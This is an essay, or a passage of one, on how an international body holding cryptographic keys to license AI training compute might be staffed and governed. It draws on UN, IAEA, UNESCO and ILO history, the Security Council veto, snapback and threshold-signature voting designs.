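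The seven-year limit on service hurt the OPCW in particular because its first inspectors included people who had worked with chemical weapons during the Cold War. Younger chemists have had few chances to gain that experience. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, the organization called former inspectors back on short contracts. Member states have also allowed the organization to rehire former inspectors, and the Director-General to keep some staff beyond the limit for work on the remaining stockpiles.

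The IAEA makes exceptions too, and keeps some inspectors and managers on longer contracts. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office warned that the IAEA would soon lose many of its senior safeguards staff, and criticised delays in filling safeguards posts.

A single limit on length of service would make little sense for a keyholder's staff. A specialist who last trained a large model in 2019 would be of limited use in judging one in 2026, so five years might be long enough for AI researchers. Inspectors who know how people hide power cables or tamper with chip enclosures become more valuable with time, and could stay for ten years or more.

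### Nationality quotas and reserved jobs

Under Article 101 of the UN Charter, competence and integrity are the main considerations in hiring, but staff should also come from as many parts of the world as possible. For some professional posts, the UN applies this geographic goal by setting a target range for the number of staff from each country. It calculates the ranges by dividing 40 per cent of the posts equally among member states, 5 per cent by population, and 55 per cent by share of UN dues.

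This formula would give the United States about 25 posts, China 24 and India 3 in a keyholder with 200 posts and the UN's members and dues. If the keyholder capped each state's share of the dues at 15 per cent, the American and Chinese figures would fall to about 17 and 19. In either case the organization would employ many people from the two leading AI powers, but neither country would come close to a majority of the staff.

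The top jobs matter more, and governments informally claim these too. Since 2007, Americans have run the UN's political department, Britons its humanitarian office and Chinese diplomats its economic department. French officials have run peacekeeping since 1997. At the IAEA in recent years, Americans have led the management department, Russians the nuclear energy department and Chinese officials the technical cooperation department. The General Assembly has declared that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed a fellow national in a senior UN post, but this has had little effect.

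*Who Runs the International System?* (2019), by Paul Novosad and Eric Werker, examined the nationalities of the UN Secretariat's most senior officials over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries had the most posts for their size. Democracies, countries with large diplomatic services, and economic and military powers were better represented than others, even after the study allowed for the supply of qualified candidates. Michal Parizek and Matthew Stephen (2021) found that the staff of UN organizations as a whole became more representative of the world between 1997 and 2015.

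These studies show who gets the jobs, but they are weaker evidence of how those people behave in them. Still, governments would be unlikely to compete for the posts if they thought nationality made no difference. A keyholder should therefore enforce the Assembly's rule in its treaty, at least for the heads of inspection and of key security. Otherwise nationals of one country could run the inspection department for decades.

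Quotas by nationality would also miss specialists' ties to companies, which matter more in AI. An Indian researcher who had spent ten years at OpenAI would count towards India's quota, but her friends, stock and future job offers might all be in San Francisco. A keyholder should limit how many of its specialists come from any one company, as well as from any one country.

### What AI experts cost

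UN professional salaries follow a scale based on the best-paid national civil service, traditionally the American one. The table compares approximate pay for technical staff in 2025.

| Employer | Yearly pay | After tax |
|---|---|---|
| UN, mid-career specialist (grade P-4) in Vienna | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, top advertised technical level | £145,000 ($190,000) | $120,000 |
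| AI company in San Francisco, experienced research engineer | $400,000 plus shares | $240,000 plus shares |

The UN salary is free of income tax, so it is worth about as much as the highest technical salary the British institute advertised. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some experts will evidently accept much less than a company would pay if they think the work is important. The institute also pays its experts more than other civil servants earn, and over half of the £145,000 was a special allowance for technical talent.

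Company shares given to staff widen the pay gap with companies, and a few researchers command far more than any public body could afford. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

The keyholder budget of €50 million a year estimated earlier included an extra €200,000 for each of 50 AI specialists. Added to the UN salary, this would give them about $355,000 after tax, more than the research engineer's salary but possibly less than that salary plus shares. The UN scale does not allow such supplements, so the keyholder would need its own pay system, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have. Inspectors might resent colleagues who earned almost three times as much, but otherwise the keyholder would probably have to borrow the specialists from governments or companies.

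### Where a keyholder needs experts

Much of a keyholder's work needs careful officials rather than AI researchers. When a company asks for licences for 50,000 chips, somebody has to check the chips' identity numbers against a register, confirm who owns them, make sure the inspectors' certificate is genuine and keep a complete record. The people who sign need to follow the procedure exactly and refuse to sign when a document is missing. A judge or an experienced bank official could learn to do this.

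It takes rare expertise to judge whether a safety argument is sound, design tests for dangerous abilities, and work out whether someone has altered a chip or disguised a training run. Specialists don't need to repeat this work for every licence. A three-month run with eighteen-day licences needs five approvals, but if nothing changes, only the first requires a full technical judgement. With 100 such runs a year, specialists would make 100 full assessments and officials would process 500 approvals.

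Signers who can't judge the science may sign whatever the specialists give them. UNMOVIC's rule for samples suggests a remedy. Two teams that do not share an employer or a nationality could assess each new run separately, and the signers would refuse or ask for a third opinion if the teams disagreed. The second team could come from a roster of trained specialists, since the keyholder would need it only for new or changed runs. But most people on the roster would have other jobs in AI, and the keyholder could not let them assess their employer's competitors or see those competitors' plans.

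### Leaving for industry

Tenure limits worsen a conflict of interest, because many AI specialists would know from their first day that they would later return to the companies whose requests they were judging. An IAEA inspector who leaves after seven years can often return to a government laboratory instead.

There is good evidence that such prospects affect decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied examiners at the US patent office, who approve or reject applications much as a keyholder's staff would. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to work for.

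The UN's own rules are narrow. For a year after leaving, staff who took part in buying goods and services may not work for the suppliers they dealt with. A keyholder should apply a longer ban, perhaps two years, to everyone who assesses requests, covering any company whose request they handled. It should also pay them for the first year if they can't find suitable work elsewhere. If seven of the 50 specialists left each year and all claimed a full year's pay, this would cost about €2 million, or 4 per cent of the budget.

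Staff hired from companies would need rules as well. They should sell their shares in AI companies and chipmakers before they start, and stay out of decisions about their former employer for several years. Many AI workers hold shares in private companies that they are not free to sell. An independent trustee could hold these shares, but the owners would still know which company's success would make them rich. It would be safer to keep these people away from individual requests and have them design tests or train inspectors.

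## Majority votes against great powers at UNESCO and elsewhere

The United States has used money, dismissals and sanctions against international organizations, but in most of them it has only one vote. At UNESCO, the Paris-based UN agency for education, science and culture, each member has one vote regardless of its size or how much it pays (UNESCO 2011), so Palau, with about 18,000 people, has as many votes as China.

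Under such rules a majority can admit a new member, refuse to seat a delegation, open a debate that powerful governments want to avoid, or approve a budget that other members mostly pay for. In the UN General Assembly, 129 of the 193 members make a two-thirds majority, and the 129 least populous members have only about 8 per cent of the world's people. Those 129 do not vote as a bloc, but the former colonies that joined the UN in the 1960s and 1970s often voted together. A great power cannot veto such a vote. If it loses, it can accept the result, stop paying its contributions or leave.

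### News and budgets at UNESCO

In 1974 UNESCO's General Conference, where all members vote, passed three resolutions condemning Israel. The US Congress then stopped paying American dues (Bite and McHugh, *UNESCO Membership*, 2003). In 1976 it paid $3.5 million, just enough to keep the American vote.

In a longer dispute, developing countries complained that a few rich countries supplied most of the world's news, entertainment and advertising, and covered everyone else badly. Western governments accepted that coverage was unbalanced but feared the proposed remedies. A draft declaration of 1976 would have made states responsible for what their mass media did abroad, and other proposals would have licensed journalists. UNESCO never adopted these ideas, perhaps partly because Congress had passed a law to withhold US dues if the organization licensed journalists.

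The United States also lost votes on money. In 1982 members voted to increase spending by 4 to 6 per cent in real terms, although the governments that voted no or abstained paid 85 per cent of the dues. A year later the United States and five allies proposed a two-year budget of $360.6 million. The conference instead approved $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions. The United States paid a quarter of the dues, so its share of the difference was about $1.7 million a year, a weak reason to leave UNESCO.

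Six weeks after that vote, the United States gave notice anyway, and it left at the end of 1984. It accused UNESCO of political bias, hostility to a free press and free markets, and poor management. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and UNESCO* had argued that the majority would consider basic changes only if it believed the United States would otherwise leave.

There is some evidence for this. In June 1985, delegates who hoped to keep Britain in UNESCO voted 33 to 6 to postpone a resolution that the Soviet Union wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Britain still left at the end of that year. Later directors-general cut staff and senior posts, and the United States returned in October 2003, almost nineteen years after leaving. By then the end of the Cold War had removed much of the reason for the original dispute, so the American departure explains only part of the change.

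Governments do not always leave after losing a vote, and the United States stayed in UNESCO after losing one on the budget in 2005. The US Mission to UNESCO's *UNESCO Adopts Program and Budget for 2006-07. US Votes No* reported that the United States again cast the only vote against the budget and 126 governments again voted for it. One American objection was that the budget paid for promoting a treaty on cultural diversity, which the United States had also opposed.

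### Palestine's admission to UNESCO

On 31 October 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. Admission required two-thirds of those voting yes or no, so 81 votes would have been enough. The 107 governments in favour made up 55 per cent of the membership and, by a rough count, paid about a quarter of the dues.

Two American laws from the 1990s forbid funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine as a full member, and they did not allow President Barack Obama to make exceptions. The United States, which owed 22 per cent of UNESCO's dues, withheld about $80 million in the 2012 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). Obama's government wanted to stay in UNESCO and asked Congress to change the law. Congress did not, and the United States lost its vote in 2013 because of its unpaid dues.

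Donald Trump's first government took the United States out of UNESCO at the end of 2018. Joe Biden's government rejoined in 2023, after Congress had suspended the funding ban, and planned to pay more than $600 million in back dues, according to Kim (2025). On 22 July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave for a third time, on 31 December 2026. The State Department cited Palestine's membership and what it called UNESCO's "globalist, ideological agenda", according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*.

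The funding laws did not stop UNESCO's members from admitting Palestine, which is still a member. They may have done more to deter other organizations, since Palestine has not become a full member of the World Health Organization or the IAEA. They also reduced American influence at UNESCO. By 2025 the United States provided only 8 per cent of UNESCO's total funding, about $75 million, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*. The earlier 22 per cent was a share of dues alone, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But UNESCO had found other donors and was better prepared for the third American departure. IGCC's *Here We Go Again* argues that the departure gives China another chance to look like the more reliable partner.

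### The United States leaves the ILO and comes back

Each country sends four delegates to the ILO, whose tribunal ruled for Bustani. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers, and each votes separately. American unions complained that in communist and many developing countries the government controlled all four.

In June 1975 the ILO's annual conference admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer. According to *The United States and the ILO*, a British official paper, this prompted the United States to decide to leave, though American discontent was older. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records Secretary of State Henry Kissinger telling the UN Secretary-General that the American labour movement was "not used to losing" and would force Congress to act if he did not.

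In November Kissinger gave the required two years' notice. He insisted in his letter that the United States "does not desire to leave the ILO", and listed four complaints: government control of workers' and employers' delegates, selective concern for human rights, disregard of due process, and growing politicization. An American memo, published by the Office of the Historian, had warned that giving notice might make the United States a lame duck or look like a bluff.

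During the notice period the ILO's members passed fewer political resolutions, but the United States still left in November 1977. The ILO lost a quarter of its income, about $20 million a year. Moonman (1978), in *Death of the ILO*, found delegates in Geneva demoralised and afraid that other countries would follow.

None of the other large members did. In February 1980 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would return, saying that the members had strengthened due process, investigated human rights in countries including the Soviet Union, and reduced politicization. This is the best evidence that leaving can change an organization. The United States had made specific complaints that the members could address, and it came back when they had largely done so.

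### One late vote at the IAEA

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi research reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. That September IAEA members voted 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, to cut off technical assistance to Israel. They also agreed to consider the following year whether to suspend its membership rights.

The General Conference voted on suspension on the morning of 24 September 1982, the last day of that year's session. Forty-three governments voted for it, 27 voted against and 16 abstained, leaving it four votes short of the required two-thirds, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983).

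In the afternoon the conference turned to delegates' credentials, the documents that show who may speak for each government. Iraq proposed rejecting Israel's credentials, and the proposal needed only a simple majority to pass. The vote was 40 to 40, and the president announced that the proposal had failed. Madagascar's delegate then said he had been in the room and wanted to vote yes. The Agency's legal director advised the president to count his vote, and the president did. The United States appealed the ruling and lost by 40 votes to 37.

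Iraq's proposal passed by 41 to 40, as the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) shows. Israel lost its seat for the rest of the final afternoon. The American, British and Italian delegations walked out, and the United States suspended its payments and most of its participation. It returned about five months later, after the Agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

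The threat of an American exit also worked elsewhere that autumn. In October the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) rejected a proposal to suspend Israel after the United States threatened to walk out and withhold its money, according to JTA's *State Department Pleased That Itu Rejected Move to Suspend Israel* (1982). At the UN General Assembly, which also kept Israel's delegation, Iran offered to join Libya in replacing any lost American dues (JTA's *UN Assembly Votes to Approve Israel's Credentials*). The offer probably reassured few governments, because the United States paid more than a quarter of a $600 million budget.

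### The telecommunication treaty of 2012

In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to update a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. The ITU's head, Hamadoun Touré, had promised they would decide by consensus. Russia, China and many Arab and African governments wanted the treaty to give states a larger role in matters such as network security and spam. The United States and most European governments feared this would help governments control the internet.

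The consensus broke down on 13 December, when Iran called for a vote on a sentence about states' right of access to telecommunication services. The sentence passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions, and the United States then announced that it would not sign the treaty. Of the 144 governments entitled to sign, 89 did so in Dubai.

No country left the ITU. The majority adopted the new treaty, but it did not bind the countries they most wanted to bind. Governments that refused it stayed under the old treaty, and telephone calls and internet traffic continued between the two groups.

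### Sixty-six bodies in one memorandum

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave or stop supporting 66 organizations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the UN climate convention, the scientific panel that assesses climate change, the UN Population Fund and the agency for women's equality. It also covers the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Many of the UN bodies are departments or programmes without separate membership, so "withdrawal" from them means the United States will stop taking part or paying, as far as American law allows.

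Rubio called the organizations redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests, according to a summary by ASIL. Lost votes can explain few of these decisions, since the organizations include bodies such as a study group on zinc, where the United States isn't outvoted on anything important. The order was also difficult to carry out. Brett Schaefer, a critic of the UN who testified to Congress in April, complained that the withdrawals had been "irregular, tardy, and incomplete" (Schaefer (2026)).

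A great power can evidently accept losing votes in an organization whose work it needs. Trump wanted to keep the IAEA and the ITU, although majorities had defeated the United States in both. His budget request for 2026 proposed cutting the main account for international dues by 83 per cent, but named the two among bodies that "make America safer and more secure", according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025).

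### Equal votes and unequal power

Governments that defend one-state-one-vote rules point out that powerful countries already have many other ways to get what they want. A small country cannot sanction a judge or pressure a secretariat by withholding its dues, and its vote is almost its only influence. Without equal votes at UNESCO, the countries that supplied the world's news would also have decided whether their dominance was a problem.

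A majority can also protect officials from great powers. In July 2026 the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to give the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, four more years. *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reports that Russia and Israel opposed him and that the United States had threatened to reassess its funding. Any of these governments could have removed him if it had held a veto over the appointment.

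The dissenters complain that majorities use technical organizations to settle unrelated disputes. In 1982 the American delegate at the IAEA called this "the pursuit of political vendettas". Belgium condemned the Israeli attack but voted against suspension, because expelling one member could easily lead to expelling others on various pretexts. Some American policymakers also object that their country pays the most and has little influence over how the money is spent.

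The complaint about money is weaker than it sounds, because dues follow the size of a country's economy, much like a tax, and rich taxpayers do not get extra votes. Whether the complaint about purpose holds depends on the case. Iraq argued that bombing an inspected reactor was an attack on the inspections themselves, and it was right that this was the Agency's business. But the majority lacked the votes to suspend Israel, so it used the check of delegates' credentials to get part of the same result.

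### If a great power loses a vote on keys

UNESCO could carry on without the United States because schools and heritage sites in other countries did not depend on American membership. A keyholder for AI compute would lose much of its purpose if the country with the most AI chips left. The remaining members would still need approval for large training runs while their strongest competitor would not, so some of them would probably leave too.

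Leaving could be hard if the chips stopped working when their last licences ran out, but a great power would foresee this and either refuse to join or insist on a way to install its own keys. The treaty should therefore settle the terms of exit in advance. It could require two years' notice, as the ILO did, with inspections continuing throughout. If a member with a large share of the chips left, the limits on the other members could lapse unless they chose to renew them. This would make joining less risky, but one departure could then end the system.

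A majority could also do damage while staying within the rules. Most countries have few advanced chips and would gain little directly from approving someone else's training run. They could make approval conditional on cheap access to the finished model, a share of the computing time or the transfer of technical knowledge.

In 1982, governments approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The convention created an authority to license mining on the deep seabed and, in some circumstances, required mining companies to sell their technology to the authority's own mining enterprise. The United States voted no and did not join. A 1994 agreement removed the compulsory transfer so that industrial countries would join. Many did, but the United States still has not.

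Countries without chips have a fair claim to some benefit, because they would share the risks of advanced AI and help enforce the treaty. They should bargain for that benefit before the treaty is signed. If they can add conditions later, they can use each licence request to ask for more.

The majority could also refuse licences to punish a government for a war or an occupation. Many people would think some of those refusals were justified, but they would give every government with enemies a reason to stay out of the system, including those whose training runs most need checking.

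### Weighted votes, double majorities and unanimity

Weighted votes would give more influence to the countries with more at stake. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. If a keyholder weighted votes by computing capacity, the United States might have a majority. Weights based on dues would be less lopsided but would shift over time. China's share of dues for the UN's regular budget has risen from about 3 per cent in 2011 to 20 per cent now.

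A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote only if most developing countries and most developed countries among those voting agree. The new limits then bind all members. A keyholder could require the approval of two-thirds of all members and seven of the ten countries with the most AI chips. The first count would protect the many countries without chips from a deal among the few that have them. The second would let any four of the ten block a change, so the United States or China would need three partners to do so.

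Under this rule, a great power could still be outvoted, as intended, but no longer by a coalition of countries with almost no chips. UNESCO's 1982 budget vote would have failed a similar test based on dues.

Unanimity suits changes to the keyholder's basic mandate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single vote against an amendment defeats it, while technical changes to the annexes follow an easier procedure. A keyholder's treaty could similarly require unanimity to change one short clause saying that approvals may depend only on the safety and security of the training run. A double majority could change the rest, such as the amount of computation that needs a licence. Changing that amount should not require unanimity, because better algorithms could make it obsolete within a year or two, and one government that benefited from the old figure could then block the change.

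These protections would be easy to evade if a simple majority could still exclude a country's delegates or reject its inspectors' papers. Any vote that would stop a member's licences, even indirectly, should need the higher threshold. The rules should also specify exactly when voting closes.

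## The Security Council veto as a model for keys held by states

If states held the keys to AI compute in their own names, the most powerful ones would probably demand a veto like the one they got in the UN Security Council. Any one of five governments can block the Council from imposing sanctions on a country or authorizing force against it.

### How the votes count

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, Security Council decisions on non-procedural matters need votes from nine of the fifteen members, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other ten members serve two-year terms and have no veto. An equivalent threshold signature would require nine of fifteen keys, including all five held by the permanent members.

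The Council has never applied the article quite so strictly. Since 1946 it has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. Abstaining lets a government tolerate a decision it does not want to endorse. Keys would not offer this choice automatically, because a chip cannot distinguish a keyholder who abstains from one who refuses. A treaty could restore the choice by letting a state with a veto sign a statement of no objection, which the chips would accept as lifting the veto but would not count towards the required approvals.

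A permanent member's no vote counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed, according to *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), a British government paper. The paper also mentions the "double veto", in which a permanent member uses its veto to settle whether a question is procedural. Keyholders could similarly argue over which voting threshold applies unless their treaty specified the threshold for each type of approval.

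Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Members have almost entirely ignored this requirement since 1960. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a state from signing for its own companies.

### Why the permanent members insisted

The Security Council veto was meant to improve on the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, where any member of the governing council could block action. At Yalta in February 1945, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed to reserve that power for the permanent members.

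*Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent group Security Council Report, gives two main reasons for the veto. The League of Nations had faltered without the United States, so the founders wanted to give the strongest countries a stake in its successor. The Council could also order military enforcement, and governments accepted that a great power should be able to block an operation that might involve its own forces.

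Smaller countries objected at the San Francisco conference later that year. Some argued that the veto violated the equality of states, and that a fixed list of permanent members would not keep up with changes in power. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy. The sponsoring governments made the same point, saying they could not be expected to take on such serious duties "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

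The objection to the fixed list of permanent members was right, and each of those members can now block changes to it, because amending the Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones. A list of AI powers could go out of date much faster. But if manufacturers put the keyholders' public keys into the chips during assembly, each new generation of chips could carry a new list, which would force governments to review it every few years.

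### Eighty years of vetoes

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | Against new UN members | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Russia has cast at least two more since then and China at least one. The 320 vetoes blocked only 265 proposals, because several governments can veto the same draft. But neither figure includes drafts that sponsors dropped because they expected a veto.

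Governments use the veto when they are outnumbered. Until the mid-1960s most UN members leaned towards the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed frequently. Decolonization then changed the membership. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970, twenty-five years after the UN was founded, and has cast more than any other country since, most often to protect Israel. A government that expects to have friends on a panel of keyholders could likewise find itself outnumbered later and want a veto.

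Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto to discuss it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes one such debate on 1 October, after Russia and China blocked an expert panel. China's delegate blamed the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and the attacks on Iran, and the European Union's delegate replied that no state should prevent the Council from functioning. The Assembly could not overrule the veto, and the embarrassment of a debate does not seem to deter governments much, since vetoes defeated seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Keyholders should still have to publish their reasons for refusing, but mainly so that other governments can judge them.

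### Baruch's plan to punish without a veto

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

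Baruch also demanded that punishment for violations be certain, and said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The permanent members would have kept their veto on everything else.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. His proposal also left the veto unchanged. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in any international authority, and in 1946 it would have been. On 30 December the Commission approved Baruch's main points by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the Commission's reports in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

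The veto clause was probably not the only reason the plan failed. Stalin already had a bomb programme, he did not want foreign inspectors, and the plan let the United States keep its bombs during the transition. Dean Acheson, the American official whose committee laid the groundwork for the plan, thought the clause was pointless because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

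Acheson's argument is weaker for AI. A keyholder can punish a violation by not renewing a licence, which is far short of war, so removing the veto would have a practical effect. That effect also gives a great power a better reason to refuse to give up its veto.

### Khrushchev's three secretaries-general

In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed putting a veto inside the UN's secretariat. He was angry about the UN's operation in the Congo and accused the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, of serving the West. He wanted to replace Hammarskjöld with three officials, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral countries, who would all have to agree. The organization's daily work would then have needed a three-of-three signature, so any one official could have stopped an order to peacekeepers.

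Hammarskjöld told the General Assembly that the institution was at stake, not one man. When Khrushchev called on him to resign on 3 October, he answered the same day, "It is very easy to resign; it is not so easy to stay on." He said that every country except the big powers needed the UN for its protection. In a lecture at Oxford in May 1961, he responded to the Soviet claim that nobody can be neutral. He accepted that officials have sympathies and opinions, but thought they could recognise them and still follow the law and the organization's principles.

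Few governments supported Khrushchev. After Hammarskjöld died that September, the Soviet Union accepted a single successor.

Khrushchev had reason to be suspicious, as the American eavesdropping through UN inspectors in Iraq later showed. But three rivals with a veto over each other could not have run an organization that had to make daily decisions. A keyholder who must renew licences every couple of weeks has the same problem. Rival states could reasonably sign a few important decisions, such as new rules or the largest training runs, but one accountable official should handle routine renewals.

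### Snapback, a veto that protects sanctions

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran planned to lift UN sanctions, but if Iran cheated, Russia or China could veto their return. Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted that July, avoided this through a procedure known as snapback, in which the Council would vote on keeping the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them.

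Any state in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep it. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the thirty days ended without a resolution, the sanctions came back. Since any permanent member could veto the resolution, Britain, France or the United States could each restore the sanctions alone, by notifying the Council and then vetoing the resolution.

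The United States tried this in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members said it no longer had the right to do so, and the Council's president took no action. The resolution specified what would happen if the Council did not hold a vote, but nobody had the authority to decide whether the procedure had properly begun.

Britain, France and Germany were still participants in the Iran nuclear deal when they sent their notice on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency, introduced the required draft resolution to continue sanctions relief on 8 September (Security Council Report (2025)). Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it on 19 September. Nine governments voted against and two abstained, so the draft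 failed without a veto. A second attempt to extend the relief failed a week later by the same vote (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*), and the sanctions returned the next day.

Russia and China do not accept that the old UN sanctions on Iran returned. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," the Russian envoy told the Council, according to RFE/RL (2025). Russia argued that the three European governments had no grounds to trigger snapback and had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. On this view, the old sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Britain says six earlier resolutions are back in force.

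The refusal mattered because enforcing sanctions still depended partly on ordinary votes. The revived sanctions committee has no fixed term, but its panel of experts does, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to renew the panel, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal, according to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*. Analysts had warned before the sanctions returned that the two governments might challenge the panel's appointment, according to Security Council Report (2025).

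Snapback therefore restored the sanctions in law but could not make Russia and China apply them. Keys would be more effective because a chip stops when its licence expires, whether or not a government accepts the decision. The inspectors and the register of chips would still be vulnerable, so their mandates and budgets should continue automatically unless members vote to end them.

A different default hurt Russia in October 2026, when the mandate of the UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara was due to expire on the 31st unless the Security Council renewed it. The United States proposed closing the mission in April 2027 and endorsing Moroccan sovereignty over the territory, and Russia vetoed the proposal on the 30th. Russia's own draft, a simple one-year extension, got 3 votes in favour, 1 against and 11 abstentions. That left the mandate due to run out the next day, according to Lederer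 (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Russia had wanted to keep the mission, but its veto meant the mission was due to end six months earlier than under the American draft.

### The options in the flexHEG reports

Aarne and Petrie consider most of these arrangements for chips that enforce international rules. They start with a small group of major states that must all sign any change, which makes it hard to use the rules for one side's political purposes. But it also means that the government least worried about a danger decides whether the group acts on it. Adding states slows the negotiations and makes this problem worse, since one of the new members is likely to be even less worried.

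The alternative to a veto is a supermajority vote, perhaps with more votes for some states than others. Aarne and Petrie think even a large multinational company might be able to bargain for a vote. A state that could not block a change alone would have to worry that the others might slow down the type of chip it uses or force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to insist on a veto. A government might accept less than a veto if it could not tell whether it would be in the majority or be the country the majority needed to restrain.

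Rules would also expire, so owners could not keep using an old version forever. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions last a month, in case engineers find bugs, and that later versions last longer. If the approvers could not agree on a replacement in time, every chip would lock. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could then switch off everybody else's by refusing to sign.

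Letting a fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules would prevent this, but the right fraction is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, a state can sign twice, publicly for the new rules and secretly for the old ones. If there are three approvers and an extension needs a majority, any two can threaten to let the rules lapse unless the third makes concessions.

Aarne and Petrie offer two technical remedies for secret double signing. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, although a government could claim that the chips it was hiding had been lost in transit. Each approver's key could also be kept inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Nobody has worked out the details of such a processor.

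A fallback to limited use would make all these choices less dangerous, because small clusters and approved work could continue after the rules or licences expired. Petrie and colleagues call this fallback a baseline and compare it to a bill of rights. If the baseline covered most popular models, chips that only run finished models might never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply.

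The baseline has weaknesses too. Engineers could not reliably correct a mistake in it later, and a model that authorities approved as safe might turn out to be unsafe. A state that could approve its own work could escape the international rules. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that a major power would accept being limited to the baseline indefinitely, because it would be shut out of frontier research.

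The simplest limit on future rules is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. It would protect owners from new restrictions, but the first rules would have to be very strict, and nobody could tighten them if better algorithms made small training runs dangerous.

### Seven keys and five signatures

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil each hold a key, and approving a training run takes five signatures. Any three of them can block a run by refusing to sign, but two cannot, because the other five can still approve it. Aarne and Petrie write that blocking takes n − k votes, where n is the number of keyholders and k is the number of signatures required, but the correct number is n − k + 1.

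The effect of those three votes depends on whether chips run or stop by default. The table compares a rule that stops chips without approval with one that stops them only if five keyholders vote to do so.

| How the seven divide over a run | Chips stop without five approvals | Chips stop only on five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 2 against | Run continues | Run continues |
| 4 for, 3 against | Chips stop | Run continues |
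| 3 for, 4 against | Chips stop | Run continues |
| 2 for, 5 against | Chips stop | Chips stop |

The two rules produce different results only when the keyholders are fairly evenly split. In that case, requiring approval protects the people who fear the run, including those in countries without a key, while requiring a vote to stop the run protects the company that owns the chips and the state that hosts them. Snapback resembles the approval requirement, except that a single government has to complain first.

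A chip cannot reliably obey an order to stop, because its owner controls what reaches it and can block the message. Petrie and colleagues conclude that licence expiry is the only dependable off switch. Designers could still get nearly the same result as a vote to stop by letting any three of the seven keyholders renew a licence, so that the chips would stop only if five refused. However, a keyholder who does nothing helps the owner in a real vote but hurts the owner when a licence needs renewing. Three friendly states could also renew a licence in secret.

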